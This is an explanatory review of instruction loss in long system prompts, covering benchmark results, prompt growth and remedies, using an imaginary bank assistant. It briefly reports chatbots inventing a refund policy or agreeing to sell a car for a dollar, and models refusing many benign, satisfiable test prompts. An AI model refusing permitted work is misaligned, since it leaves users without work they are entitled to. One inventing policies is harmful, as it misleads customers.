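# Instruction Loss in Long System Prompts and the Control of Deployed Language Model Applications

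## What a system prompt does and what it means to lose an instruction

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company puts before every conversation between its customers and a language model. The same model can tutor schoolchildren, write software or answer questions about a current account. The system prompt gives it a name, a job, a tone and a list of things to avoid. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the prompts behind 88 commercial products, describes the system prompt as the main way developers turn a general model into a particular product.

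A company's control over its application, meaning the degree to which its rules determine what the application says and does, therefore depends on how reliably the model follows the prompt. An instruction loss occurs when the model fails to act on an instruction in the prompt, and the company is still responsible for the result. Lin and colleagues describe a customer service agent that invented a refund policy, after which a tribunal found that the firm had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot's accuracy, and a car dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a $76,000 vehicle for one dollar. They attribute both cases at least partly to instructions that nobody had written, but a company is no better off if it writes an instruction and the model ignores it.

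### Tokens, the context window and the two parties

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rare word or a punctuation mark. It generates a reply from a single sequence of tokens containing the system prompt, the conversation so far and any documents the application has fetched. The context window is the maximum length of this sequence. The model computes the next token from the sequence, appends it, and repeats until the reply is complete.

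Two parties write into that sequence. The operator is the person or company that builds and runs the application, and the user is whoever talks to it. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, also distinguishes operators who build on its programming interface from end users. The application labels every message with a role. OpenAI (2024) used "developer" for messages from the application's builder, a role formerly named "system", and "user" for input from end users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" that gives each instruction a level of authority, so that the model should follow the higher one when two conflict.

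The specification describes how OpenAI's models should behave, and OpenAI concedes that they do not yet fully match it. Ordinary code that blocks transfers above a limit runs every time, but an instruction in a system prompt is more text in the model's input, and it works only because training has made the model likely to comply.

Training also shapes a model's behaviour, even when there is no system prompt. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude is over 35,000 tokens long, more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5. Operators can edit the system prompt but not what Anthropic trained into the model.

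### A bank with forty rules

An imaginary bank's support assistant runs on a system prompt of 40 rules. Twelve are prohibitions, such as never promising a refund and never asking for a PIN. Some of the other 28 name tasks, such as explaining how to dispute a card payment, and some are format rules, such as a limit of 150 words. The rest are conditional rules, which apply only in certain situations. For example, if a customer reports a payment she does not recognise, the assistant must offer to block the card.

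Real prompts contain all of these. Lawfare quotes a conditional rule from Claude Opus 4.5's prompt, under which the model should leave out bullet points, headers and bold type if the person asks for minimal formatting. Lin and colleagues' collection includes the prohibition "NEVER lie or make things up." The bank's proportion of prohibitions is also ordinary. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, counted imperatives in 407 system prompts and found that between 29% and 37% were negative, depending on the type of application. Some rules are both conditional and prohibitive, such as "if the customer asks about investments, never name a fund," and these count here as prohibitions.

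About ten of the bank's 40 rules apply to any one request. The mortgage rules, for example, don't apply to a question about a lost card. But the instruction load, the number of instructions the model must hold at the same time, is still 40, because all of them are in its context and it has to pick out the ten that apply. Conditional rules make this harder, because the model can misjudge whether the condition is met or what the rule then requires.

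### Four ways to lose an instruction

The simplest kind of loss occurs when the model overlooks an instruction even though nothing conflicts with it. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews the tests of instruction following published since 2023, including one with up to 500 simultaneous instructions in which most errors at high numbers were omissions. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller example in which a prompt asks for a translation of some code, a faster algorithm and a summary, and the model does one job and neglects the others.

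A model can also fail to follow an instruction because another contradicts it. Suppose one of the bank's rules demands a complete answer to every question and another caps replies at 150 words. The model cannot follow both when a question is complicated, and the operator gets no warning about which rule it broke. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, found a coding agent whose prompt contained both "ALWAYS use" and "NEVER use" for the same tool.

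An instruction can also fade, meaning it stays in the context window but the model follows it less often as the conversation grows longer. Kutomanov reports on SEQUOR, a 2026 test in which models had to follow constraints over 50 turns of dialogue. Accuracy fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last with a single constraint, and by more than 38% with several at once. A judging model scored the replies, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures.

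Finally, compaction can delete the instruction. When a conversation is about to exceed the context window, the application replaces the history with a summary, and anything the summary omits is lost. The system prompt usually survives because most applications send it again with each request. But compaction can remove material added later, such as a customer's request not to receive phone calls or a policy document that the application loaded halfway through. Mason describes such a design flaw in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, where the summary's required structure caused stored data to be lost. Google fixed the symptom but, according to Mason, did not change the structure.

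Tian and colleagues include an entry for instructions forgotten over time. In their example, a programmer specifies one testing tool and later gets tests written for another. They attribute this to the directive scrolling out of view, which doesn't distinguish fading from deletion. The distinction matters to an operator because repeating a faded rule may restore its effect, while a deleted rule has to be put back into the text first.

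In all four cases the customer sees the assistant promise her a refund, but the bank can tell the cases apart. It can ask the same question in a fresh conversation. If the assistant now follows the rule, the length of the old conversation was probably to blame, and the bank can check the text the application actually sent to see whether the rule was still there. If the assistant breaks the rule again, the bank can look for another rule that contradicts it. It can fairly call the rule "overlooked" only if it finds no contradiction.

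### Two rates, and one reply to ten rules

Researchers report instruction following in two ways, and the numbers can lie far apart. Suppose $m$ replies, each subject to $n$ instructions, and let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if reply $i$ follows instruction $j$ and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{per-instruction rate} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}, \qquad \text{all-instruction rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}.$$

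The per-instruction rate is the share of individual instructions that the model follows. The all-instruction rate is the share of replies in which it follows every instruction, so missing even one gives a reply a score of zero. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) is the source of these formulas and calls the two rates instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy.

If a customer of the bank writes that she does not recognise a payment and wants her money back, ten rules apply to the reply.

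| Rule | Kind | What can check it | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how to dispute a payment | task | judging model | yes |
| Give the number of the card-blocking line | task | program | yes |
| Stay under 150 words | format | program | yes |
| End with the case number | format | program | yes |
| Write politely and without slang | format | judging model | yes |
| If the payment is unknown to the customer, offer to block the card | conditional | judging model | yes |
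| If the customer sounds distressed, offer a call with a person | conditional | judging model | yes |
| Never ask for a PIN | prohibition | judging model | yes |
| Never name a competing bank | prohibition | program | yes |
| Never promise a refund | prohibition | judging model | no |

This reply scores 0.9 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

Over many replies, the relation between the per-instruction rate and the all-instruction rate depends on how the misses are distributed. Suppose 100 replies, each subject to ten rules, contain 100 misses in total, so the per-instruction rate is 0.9. If every reply contains exactly one miss, the all-instruction rate is 0. If ten replies break all ten rules and the rest break none, it is 0.9. If misses are independent, it is about $0.9^{10}$, or 0.35. Harada and colleagues tested the independence assumption and found that multiplying the individual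 success rates, measured with ten instructions present, predicted the all-instruction rate to within 0.02 on average. If misses are independent, a bank that wants 95% of its replies free of any miss needs each of the ten rules to hold about 99.5% of the time.

Both rates count every broken rule equally, whether a reply omits a case number or promises a refund, so an operator also needs separate figures for each rule.

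### When a program can check, and when it takes a judge

A program can check a reply by counting words, searching for a phone number or comparing the text with a list of competitors' names. It gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing to run. Harada and colleagues built their text-writing test entirely from rules that a program can check: required or forbidden words, length, formatting, letter case, punctuation, and how the text begins and ends.

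Searching for the word "refund" isn't a reliable way to check the rule "Never promise a refund." An assistant can promise one without using the word ("you'll have it back by Friday"), and it can mention refunds without breaking the rule. Checking a rule like this requires interpreting the reply, so researchers and operators use a second language model, called the judge. Six of the ten rules in the table above need a judge, including the one the reply broke.

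Language models can be lenient judges of whether a reply follows its instructions. Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, assess replies that a program had also checked. With five instructions, GPT-4o judged that 81.5% of replies followed all of them, while the program found 57.4%. With ten, the figures were 65.7% and 21.3%. If the program was right, GPT-4o wrongly passed at least 44.4% of all replies in the ten-instruction case, which is at least 56% of the replies that missed an instruction. The equivalent minimum for five instructions is 57%. GPT-4o may therefore have been about equally lenient in both cases, and the gap may have widened because more replies were faulty.

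That was a single old judge given no examples, and newer ones may well do better. The comparison is also possible only for rules that a program can check. The refund rule would need human readers instead. It seems wise to treat an all-instruction rate from a judging model as possibly much too high, particularly when there are many instructions.

### How long real prompts are, and why they grow

Companies seldom disclose their system prompts, so most of what researchers know about their length comes from leaks. Patsakis and colleagues gathered 407 prompts from 62 vendors in June and July 2026, but only 31 were official publications, and the researchers could not verify the rest. Prompts averaged 5,630 words for chat assistants, 3,878 for coding agents, and 1,368 for narrow assistants embedded in another product, the group most similar to the bank's assistant. The spread within each group is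 larger than its average, so a typical prompt may be much shorter than the average.

Anthropic publishes prompts for its chat models. Patsakis and colleagues could match five of them with leaked versions. The published versions ran from 2,677 words (Fable 5) to 3,678 (Opus 4.7), while the leaked ones averaged 20,215 words, and most of the difference was material about tools and protocols. Some coding agents' prompts are also openly available. Mason measured them from public software packages in February 2026 and found 1,490 lines for Anthropic's Claude Code, 298 for OpenAI's Codex CLI and 245 for Gemini CLI.

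Word count is a poor measure of instruction load, though, since a long description of a search tool may contain few rules. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) instead tracked 247,694 individual instructions across 1,867 software repositories, in the files of standing instructions that programmers keep for their coding agents. The median file ended with 39 instructions, almost exactly the bank's number. Over a file's life the count more than tripled, and files gained a net 4.7 instructions per saved revision, excluding wholesale rewrites.

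Chakrabarti's explanation is that people find it easy to add a rule but are afraid to remove one. Somebody at the bank sees the assistant recommend a rival's savings account and adds a line forbidding it. Two years later nobody remembers why the line is there. Removing it as a test proves little, because another rule may prevent the same problem. Each then looks unnecessary when tested alone, but removing both brings the problem back. A thorough audit would have to try every subset of the rules, and 40 rules have more than a trillion subsets. A note of the original reason would settle the matter, but only 0.9% of the instructions in his data came with one. Two thirds of all removals happened in rewrites that deleted at least three quarters of a file, after which the file grew again, faster than before.

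System prompts for support assistants may behave differently from programmers' files, but there is similar pressure to add rules. Anthropic notes that rules often fail to anticipate every situation, and each unanticipated situation is a reason to add another. Mason concluded that Claude Code's prompt had grown "by accretion". Lin and colleagues found that average prompt length rose from about 9,000 characters for products from 2024 to over 30,000 by the end of 2025, although they compared different products rather than tracking the same prompts over time.

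### Four remedies and what divides them

Researchers disagree about how to write system prompts. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on the subject, cites some who hold that more specific prompts work best and others who get better results from shorter ones.

Some people argue that operators should write fewer instructions, because models follow each one less reliably as the number rises. Others would keep all the rules together in one better model, which can weigh each rule against the others. A third group would divide the tasks among separate models with short prompts, and some of this group would give permitted tasks to one set of models and forbidden tasks to another. A fourth group would remove prohibitions from the prompt wherever possible and enforce them in software, so that a refund above the limit fails regardless of what the model writes.

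The right fix depends on why models lose instructions, since moving rules into separate prompts does little for a rule that fades over fifty turns. If the work is divided among several models, a rule may also be lost when one model passes a task to the next. It is still unclear whether the bank's twelve prohibitions work better in the main prompt, beside the tasks they limit, or in a separate checker that only looks for violations.

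## The case for short prompts

Supporters of short prompts hold that a model can follow only so many instructions at once, so an operator who cares about its rules should write fewer of them. On this view, the model may miss the bank's fortieth rule, and adding that rule also makes the model a little less likely to follow the other 39. Researchers have tested this by giving models more and more rules and counting how many they miss. Compliance declined in every test, but the number of rules at which models fail ranges from about three to several thousand.

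### How small misses add up

If misses are independent, a model that follows each rule 98% of the time will follow every rule in 82% of replies when there are ten rules ($0.98^{10}$) and in 45% when there are forty ($0.98^{40}$). For 95% of replies to follow all forty rules, the bank would need a model that follows each rule 99.87% of the time, compared with 99.5% for ten rules.

This arithmetic alone is a weak reason to delete rules. If the bank drops thirty useful rules, its all-instruction rate rises from 45% to 82% only because there are fewer rules to break, which doesn't help the customer. The case for short prompts depends on the model following each remaining rule more often once the others are gone.

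There is good evidence for the stronger claim. Kutomanov reports that in a test by Harada and colleagues, GPT-4o followed an instruction 94% of the time when it was the only one, and followed each instruction 85% of the time when there were ten. If each rate had stayed at 94%, the model would have followed all ten in 54% of replies, but it did so in 21%. Compounding explains part of the fall, and the rest comes from the model following each instruction less reliably when it is given others.

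### Five hundred keywords

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called IFScale. A model writes a business report, and each instruction tells it to include one exact word, such as "accountability". The 500 words come from the annual reports that American companies file with their regulator. The researchers raised the number of instructions from 10 to 500 in steps of ten, with five random sets of words at each step, and used a program to search the model's reports for the words.

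They ran 20 models from seven providers. The best included 68% of the words at 500 instructions, which means that it left out 160 words per report. Accuracy fell in three different ways:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which both reason at length before answering, stayed close to perfect up to 150 instructions or more, then fell off and became erratic.
- GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost accuracy at a roughly constant rate.
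- Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout dropped steeply almost from the start and levelled out somewhere between 7% and 15%.

An operator using a model like o3 could therefore add rules for a long time without seeing any harm, but would notice the delay. o3 took 26 seconds to write a report with ten required words and 220 seconds to write one with 250.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the figures are out of date. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a May 2026 post by Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI applications, reports a rerun. Three of the old models gave much the same curves as before. Newer ones included all 500 words, so Arize had to enlarge the vocabulary to 10,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at about 750, while GPT-5.5 still included 99% of them at 5,000. Arize has yet to publish a full methodology, and it made only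 92 calls to GPT-5.5. But the gap is too large for 150 or 200 instructions to be a credible limit for a current model.

### One to twelve harder rules

Including a particular word is about the easiest thing an operator can ask of a model. Vasileva (2026) tested harder rules, and far fewer of them, in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*. Her test, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, has 36 types of rule, and each prompt combines one to twelve of them. One prompt asks for a short essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". A program discards contradictory combinations in advance and checks every reply. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each answered 4,527 prompts.

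Averaged over the models, the per-instruction rate with $k$ rules follows a simple law:

$$\text{per-instruction rate}(k) \approx 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}.$$

The average model follows a single rule 72% of the time, and each additional rule multiplies the rate by 0.922. For eight rules, this formula gives 40.8%, and Vasileva measured 40.7%. She fitted the formula to prompts with one to eight rules. When she tested it on prompts with nine to twelve rules, its average error was 0.2 percentage points.

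The all-instruction rate fell much faster, from 70.7% with one rule to 5.7% with eight. GPT-5.5, the best model by a wide margin, dropped below 50% at seven rules. Twelve of the fifteen models were below 50% by the third rule.

The law describes an average, and some models differ greatly from it. Claude Opus 4.7 did better with three rules (84.8% per rule) than with one (78.9%), whereas DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 80.8% with one rule to 12.1% with eight. Part of DeepSeek's decline came from the limit on output length. When Vasileva allowed it a longer output, the factor by which each extra rule multiplied its rate rose from 0.730 to 0.877. Claude Opus 4.7 moved from tenth place to second after a similar change. Models that reason before answering can reach the output limit before they finish the reply, and the program then counts the missing text as broken rules.

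Vasileva also tested three ways to improve compliance with longer prompts, using three models for each method. Asking a model to plan before writing made no consistent difference. Having the model correct its own reply in a second pass, or counting the best of five attempts, let models handle one or two more rules before the all-instruction rate fell below 50%. This is fairly good evidence for keeping prompts short, since an operator can't easily use extra computation to make up for the compliance lost by adding rules.

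### Whether the misses are independent

Vasileva concludes that the failures are nearly independent, because the average correlation between pairs of rules is only 0.067, where zero means that failing one rule has no bearing on failing the other and one means that they always fail together. But if eight rules each held 40.7% of the time and failed independently, all eight would hold at once $0.407^8$ of the time, or under 0.1%. The measured rate is 5.7%, about 75 times higher.

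Some of the gap comes from averaging over unequal models. With eight rules, GPT-5.5 follows each one 80.2% of the time, so it should follow all eight in $0.802^8$, or 17%, of replies. DeepSeek V4 Pro follows each one 12.1% of the time, which gives almost zero. The strong models produce almost all the replies that follow every rule, and a calculation based on the average rate misses most of these. Raising each model's own rate to the eighth power and averaging the fifteen results gives 1.5%.

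Differences in difficulty between rules don't have the same effect if the rules are drawn at random. Some prompts draw eight easy rules, but others draw eight hard ones or a mixture, and the average comes out no higher than if every rule were equally hard. It would be higher only if easy rules appeared together more often than expected by chance. That may happen to some extent here, because the program that removes contradictory combinations discards more of them as the number of rules grows.

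The rest of the gap has to come largely from failures that occur together. Even a correlation of 0.067 matters when eight rules make 28 pairs. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated trials, it raises the 1.5% to about 2.7%. The correlation is also a median over models, so it may not reflect those that break many rules at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed, and a refusal breaks most of the rules together.

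The same thing shows up within a single model. Given five rules, Claude Opus 4.7 followed each one 80.2% of the time. If its misses were independent, 33% of its replies would be clean, but at least 50% were. "Nearly independent" is therefore too strong a description of the misses on these rules. The compounding formula worked much better on Harada and colleagues' easier rules, and an operator should probably treat it as a pessimistic estimate of the share of clean replies.

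### Almost no clean replies at eighty rules

The bank's forty rules are more than Vasileva tested. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models on writing a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules are always present: a word-count range, a paragraph count, a required first word, a required closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others each require or forbid a particular word. The figures below are all-instruction rates, each from 160 replies.

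| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Eliav describes the rate as zero by 80 rules, which is nearly right because Gemini produced only three clean replies and Qwen 27B only one. Neither produced any at 120 rules. Eliav also wrote the rules in four formats (bulleted markdown, plain text, prose and a table) and placed them either in the system prompt or in the user's message. The rate collapsed at about the same number of rules every time, so reformatting a long prompt doesn't seem to be a substitute for shortening it.

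The share of clean replies also falls too fast for compounding alone to explain. If Sonnet 5 had kept the per-rule reliability it had at ten rules, 77% of its replies would have been clean at forty, but only 23.8% were. If misses are independent, its per-rule reliability fell from 99.4% to 96.5%, which makes a miss on any given rule more than five times as likely. The mix of rules can't easily explain this, because the five structural rules are harder than the others and make up half of the ten but only an eighth of the forty.

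Another explanation is that added requirements make the writing task itself harder, even if the model keeps track of them all. Every required word has to fit into the same short essay, within the same word limit and number of paragraphs. Kutomanov argues that each new rule in a test like this narrows the set of acceptable replies. He cites Harada and colleagues' programming test, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro kept lines of code under 80 characters 97% and 99% of the time when that was the only style rule. With five more rules, they managed 2% and 20%. Nobody can tell from such results how much of the drop is due to the model's limits and how much to the difficulty of the combined task.

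I doubt the bank would care much about the distinction, since its rules also have to fit into one reply of 150 words.

It matters for the remedy, because loosening the word limit might then help as much as deleting rules. Eliav advises redesigning a prompt once it reaches about forty rules, by splitting the rules across turns, tools or a separate checking pass. But the experiment didn't test splitting, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

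### Why the limits lie so far apart

Kutomanov avoids the problem of entangled rules by measuring a model with the simplest rule he could find. Each rule is an instruction to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so no rule affects what another allows, and a program can determine the right word at every position. He defines instruction capacity as the number of rules a model can hold while still getting a chosen share of the replacements right.

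GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had a capacity of 37 or 38 rules at 95% accuracy, based on 642,430 replacements. Its capacity halved to 18 or 19 rules at the highest density of replacements. Even 95% is a modest standard, because if 37 rules each applied once and the misses were independent, only 15% of the texts would have no misses. Kutomanov hopes to use such measurements to calibrate a meter for the load of any prompt, which would let the bank compare its forty rules with its model's capacity. So far he has published the measurement only for this one old model.

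| Test | Typical rule | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaroslawicz and colleagues | include a word | per-instruction rate | best model 68% at 500 |
| Arize | include a word | per-instruction rate | best model 99% at 5,000 |
| Kutomanov | replace a word | per-instruction rate | 95% at 37 or 38 |
| Eliav | include or avoid a word, plus five structural rules | all-instruction rate | near zero at 80 |
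| Vasileva | exact counts, banned letters, sentence order | all-instruction rate | best model below 50% at 7 |

GPT-5.5 is the best model in two of these rows, one with 5,000 rules and the other with seven. Much of the difference comes from the type of rule. A model can satisfy a keyword rule with one word anywhere in the report, but every word of a reply can break a rule about letters, and every sentence affects a sentence count. In Vasileva's test, models obeyed a ban on a single word 98% of the time when it was the only rule and 87% of the time when it was among eight or more. They met an exact sentence count 100% of the time when it was the only rule, but 54% of the time on average across all the rule counts tested. She found that, as rules are added, compliance generally falls fastest for those a model must track throughout the reply.

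Results also depend on the measure used. If misses are independent, a model that includes 99% of 150 required words would include all of them in only 22% of its reports. When a model refused, Jaroslawicz and colleagues sent the prompt again, while Vasileva recorded a failure. The choice of scorer can also change the limit on the number of instructions. If an operator sets the limit where half the replies follow every instruction, it falls between five and ten instructions when replies are scored by the program in Harada and colleagues' comparison, and above ten when they are scored by the lenient GPT-4o judge.

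A single maximum number of rules for all prompts therefore makes little sense. The bank's ban on naming competitors resembles the word bans that models follow well even when a prompt has many rules, while the bank's 150-word limit is more like the count requirements that models stop following early as rules are added.

### Prompts from working applications

*AGENTIF* (2025) tests models on instructions from real agent applications, which average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. According to Kutomanov, the best model followed fewer than 30% of the instructions completely, and models struggled most with tool descriptions and complicated structures of constraints. A model can score this low while still following most individual constraints. If it followed each of 11.9 constraints 90% of the time, it would get about 29% of the instructions completely right. *AGENTIF* advises against overly long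 instructions and suggests breaking the task into parts with shorter instructions.

Kutomanov also describes AdvancedIF, a set of 1,645 conversations written by experts, each with up to 20 criteria. GPT-5 met every criterion in 77.9% of them, a much better result with a comparable number of requirements. However, the responses were scored by a model, and its scores agreed only moderately with the experts'.

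Both tests use more realistic instructions than a list of keywords, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of length. A long prompt usually describes a harder task than a short one, so a model may do worse on it for reasons unrelated to the number of rules. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, someone would have to delete rules from a working prompt, keep the task the same, and check whether the model follows the remaining rules more often.

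### Rules that do not apply

One objection to the synthetic tests is that all their rules apply to every reply, while only about ten of the bank's forty do. Vasileva partly accepts this. She calls twelve rules a stress test and estimates that real systems usually combine two to six high-level constraints with unstated norms, but she adds that her models already break down at five or six.

Supporters of short prompts can reply that a rule reduces performance even when it doesn't apply, because it still adds to the instruction load. Vasileva cites 2026 work by Lv and colleagues in which performance fell from 60% to 48% as a prompt gained sub-tasks. They attributed the loss to the model's attention to inactive sub-tasks, and recovered 6 to 10 points by redirecting that attention to the active ones. However, Kutomanov's capacity figure doubles when replacements are less dense, which suggests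 that a rule reduces performance less when the model seldom has to act on it.

Sonnet 5's results allow a rough estimate of how many of the bank's replies would be clean. If the thirty inactive rules did no harm, the ten active ones would give about 94% clean replies, as in Eliav's ten-rule test. If the inactive rules did as much harm as active ones, the model would follow each of the ten active rules 96.5% of the time, and about 70% of replies would be clean. The true figure is probably between these two, but it could be lower because the bank's rules differ from Eliav's and many are conditional.

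### Which rules to cut

The bank can't delete the thirty rules that are irrelevant to a question about a lost card, because the next customer may ask about a mortgage. The harm from deleting a rule depends on how often the rule applies and how often the model would do the right thing without it.

In Eliav's figures, Sonnet 5's reliability on each rule was 2.9 points higher with ten rules than with forty, or about 0.1 points for every rule removed. With ten rules active in each reply, removing one rule would prevent about one miss per hundred replies. A rule is therefore worth keeping if it applies to more than about one request in a hundred, assuming the model would never follow it without the instruction and all misses are equally bad. The threshold is lower if inactive rules do less harm than active ones.

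By this reasoning, a mortgage rule that matters in 3% of conversations should stay. An instruction to be polite can probably go, because current models are polite without it. The ban on promising refunds should stay even if refunds rarely come up, since one false promise of a refund may do more harm than a hundred missing case numbers.

Contradictory rules are also good candidates for removal. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* that tension between instructions grows with their number and is an important factor in the decline. Ten rules form 45 pairs that might conflict, and forty form 780. Vasileva found little interference between rules, but her program had already removed the combinations that clash. Companies usually haven't checked their prompts for such conflicts. Elder and colleagues offer a tool that scores the conflict in a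 set of instructions, which operators can use to see how a new rule is likely to affect the others before adding it.

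## The case for one model that holds every instruction

The bank could instead keep all forty rules in one prompt and rely on a better model to follow them. Supporters of this approach expect the number of rules a model can follow to rise as models improve. They also argue that one model that sees every rule and the whole conversation makes consistent decisions, while several models that each see only a part often make decisions that conflict.

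### Decisions that have to fit together

Yan (2025), a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argues bluntly for coherence in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools. Yan imagines one that splits the job of building a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes, between two helpers. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario, and the other builds a bird that moves nothing like the original.

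Giving both helpers the original task is not enough, because earlier parts of the conversation may affect what the task means. Even if both have the full history, the bird and the background may end up in different visual styles, because the helpers work at the same time and can't see each other's choices. Yan's principle is that "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results." By default, he would rule out any design that violates this principle, and his simplest alternative is a single agent that does everything in sequence. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with Yan, compares splitting a task between agents to a game of telephone.

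The bank could run into the same problem. Suppose one model explains how to dispute a payment and another handles the card. The first tells the customer to check her next purchase, as if the card still worked, while the second blocks the card. Neither model has broken a rule, but the combined reply makes no sense. Some rules also apply to the whole reply, such as a limit of 150 words. Two models can't keep to that limit together unless each is given the length of the other's part.

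Yan's evidence is his company's experience rather than a measurement. In his best example, many coding tools in 2024 had a large model describe a change and a small model rewrite the file, because large models were bad at formatting edits. The small model often misread slightly ambiguous instructions. By 2025, models had improved enough that a single one usually did both jobs.

### A partial change of mind

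Ten months later, *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reported that some divided systems now work at Cognition, as long as "writes stay single-threaded", meaning that only one agent makes changes while others advise it. Yan still regards networks of freely negotiating agents as mostly a distraction.

One system that works is a reviewer that reads Devin's code. It finds an average of two bugs per submitted change, and about 58% of them are severe. Yan had previously recommended sharing as much context as possible, but the reviewer worked best when it shared none with the coding agent beforehand. He argues that a model makes worse decisions as its context grows, and that a reviewer that hasn't seen the user's instructions is freer to question them. The coding agent then uses its fuller context to decide which reported bugs to fix.

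This is a concession to people who want shorter contexts, but the coding agent's context is long because it has worked for hours, not because its operator wrote forty rules. The size of the benefit is unclear because Cognition sells these products and Yan gives no figures for a reviewer with shared context.

Cognition also let a small, fast model consult a larger one. The small model, SWE-1.5, was too weak to judge when to consult the larger one or what to ask it. Consulting worked well only when both models were strong, and the best simple solution was to give the consulted model a copy of the whole context. Devin can now also divide a large job among other Devins, but Yan writes that agents wrongly delegate as if their helpers had the same context. He now accepts the use of more models than he did in 2025, but he still wants one model to have the whole task in its context and make the decisions.

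### Successive models on the same test

Vasileva's test also allows a comparison between generations. The rates below cover all satisfiable prompts, with one to twelve rules each.

| Model | Per-instruction rate | All-instruction rate | Rules at which under half of replies are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 34.0% | 18.8% | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 35.6% | 23.2% | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 7 |
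| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6% | 31.6% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0% | 49.6% | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.6% | 11.6% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.4% | 15.0% | 2 |

The jump to GPT-5.5 is large, but refusals by earlier models exaggerate it. GPT-5.2 failed 81% of the prompts, about half of them by refusing, so it refused roughly 40% of all prompts. If it had answered those as well as it answered the rest, its all-instruction rate would have been about 32%. The same correction gives GPT-5.4 Pro about 38%. Both are still far below GPT-5.5's 64%, so fewer refusals explain only part of the gain, and GPT-5.5 also follows more rules.

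The gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is less certain. Opus 4.7's rank depended heavily on how much output Vasileva allowed it, and some of the gain could come from such settings.

Larger models don't always follow more rules. Meta's Llama models stayed at two rules, even though the 405B version has nearly six times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the 70B version. Training methods may matter more than size. The limit also remains for easier rules, since Claude Sonnet 5 seldom followed all forty of Eliav's. A bank that waits for a better model will probably get one, but it can't tell in advance whether that model will follow all forty of its own rules.

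### Training on many rules at once

Developers can train models to follow long lists of rules. In *RECAST*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) created 30,000 training examples with more rules than those in earlier datasets, which they say had at most ten per example. A program recorded rules that each existing answer already met, such as its number of paragraphs. Language models proposed qualitative rules, such as a formal tone, and discarded any that the answer didn't meet. Models then wrote a compatible set of these rules into the original request. Several models answered the new request, and a vote among models selected the best answer.

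The researchers first trained two small open models to imitate the selected answers. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts, a scorer rates each one, and training makes the higher-rated attempts more likely.

The reward for each reply was the fraction of instructions it followed, so a reply that followed nine of ten scored 0.9. A stricter reward would give zero unless the reply followed all ten. That is closer to what the bank wants, but a model can't learn much from it while it almost always fails. If 5% of replies follow every instruction, eight independent attempts will all get zero about 66% of the time. An average reward avoids this problem, but it counts every broken rule equally.

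Guo and colleagues tested the models at four levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, Llama 3.1 8B followed every instruction in 6.5% of its replies after both stages of training, compared with 3.5% for Meta's own instruction-trained version. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 7.0% and 3.0%. Both models came close to GPT-4o's 7.0%, but they still broke at least one instruction in more than nine replies out of ten. At the easiest level, Llama gained 1.5 points and Qwen lost 2.

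Language models judged whether replies followed the qualitative rules, but Vasileva objects that such judges also struggle with many rules at once. The results for rules that a program can check are therefore better evidence. At the hardest level, the share of Llama's replies that followed all of these rules rose from 6% to 10%. That is encouraging for a small model but far below the reliability a bank needs.

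*AdvancedIF* (2025) describes a related method, RIFL, which can also cover instructions that a program can't check. For each complex instruction, RIFL generates a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good reply. It then trains a separate model to judge replies against the rubric and uses its judgments as feedback for reinforcement learning. *AdvancedIF* reports a significant improvement in instruction following.

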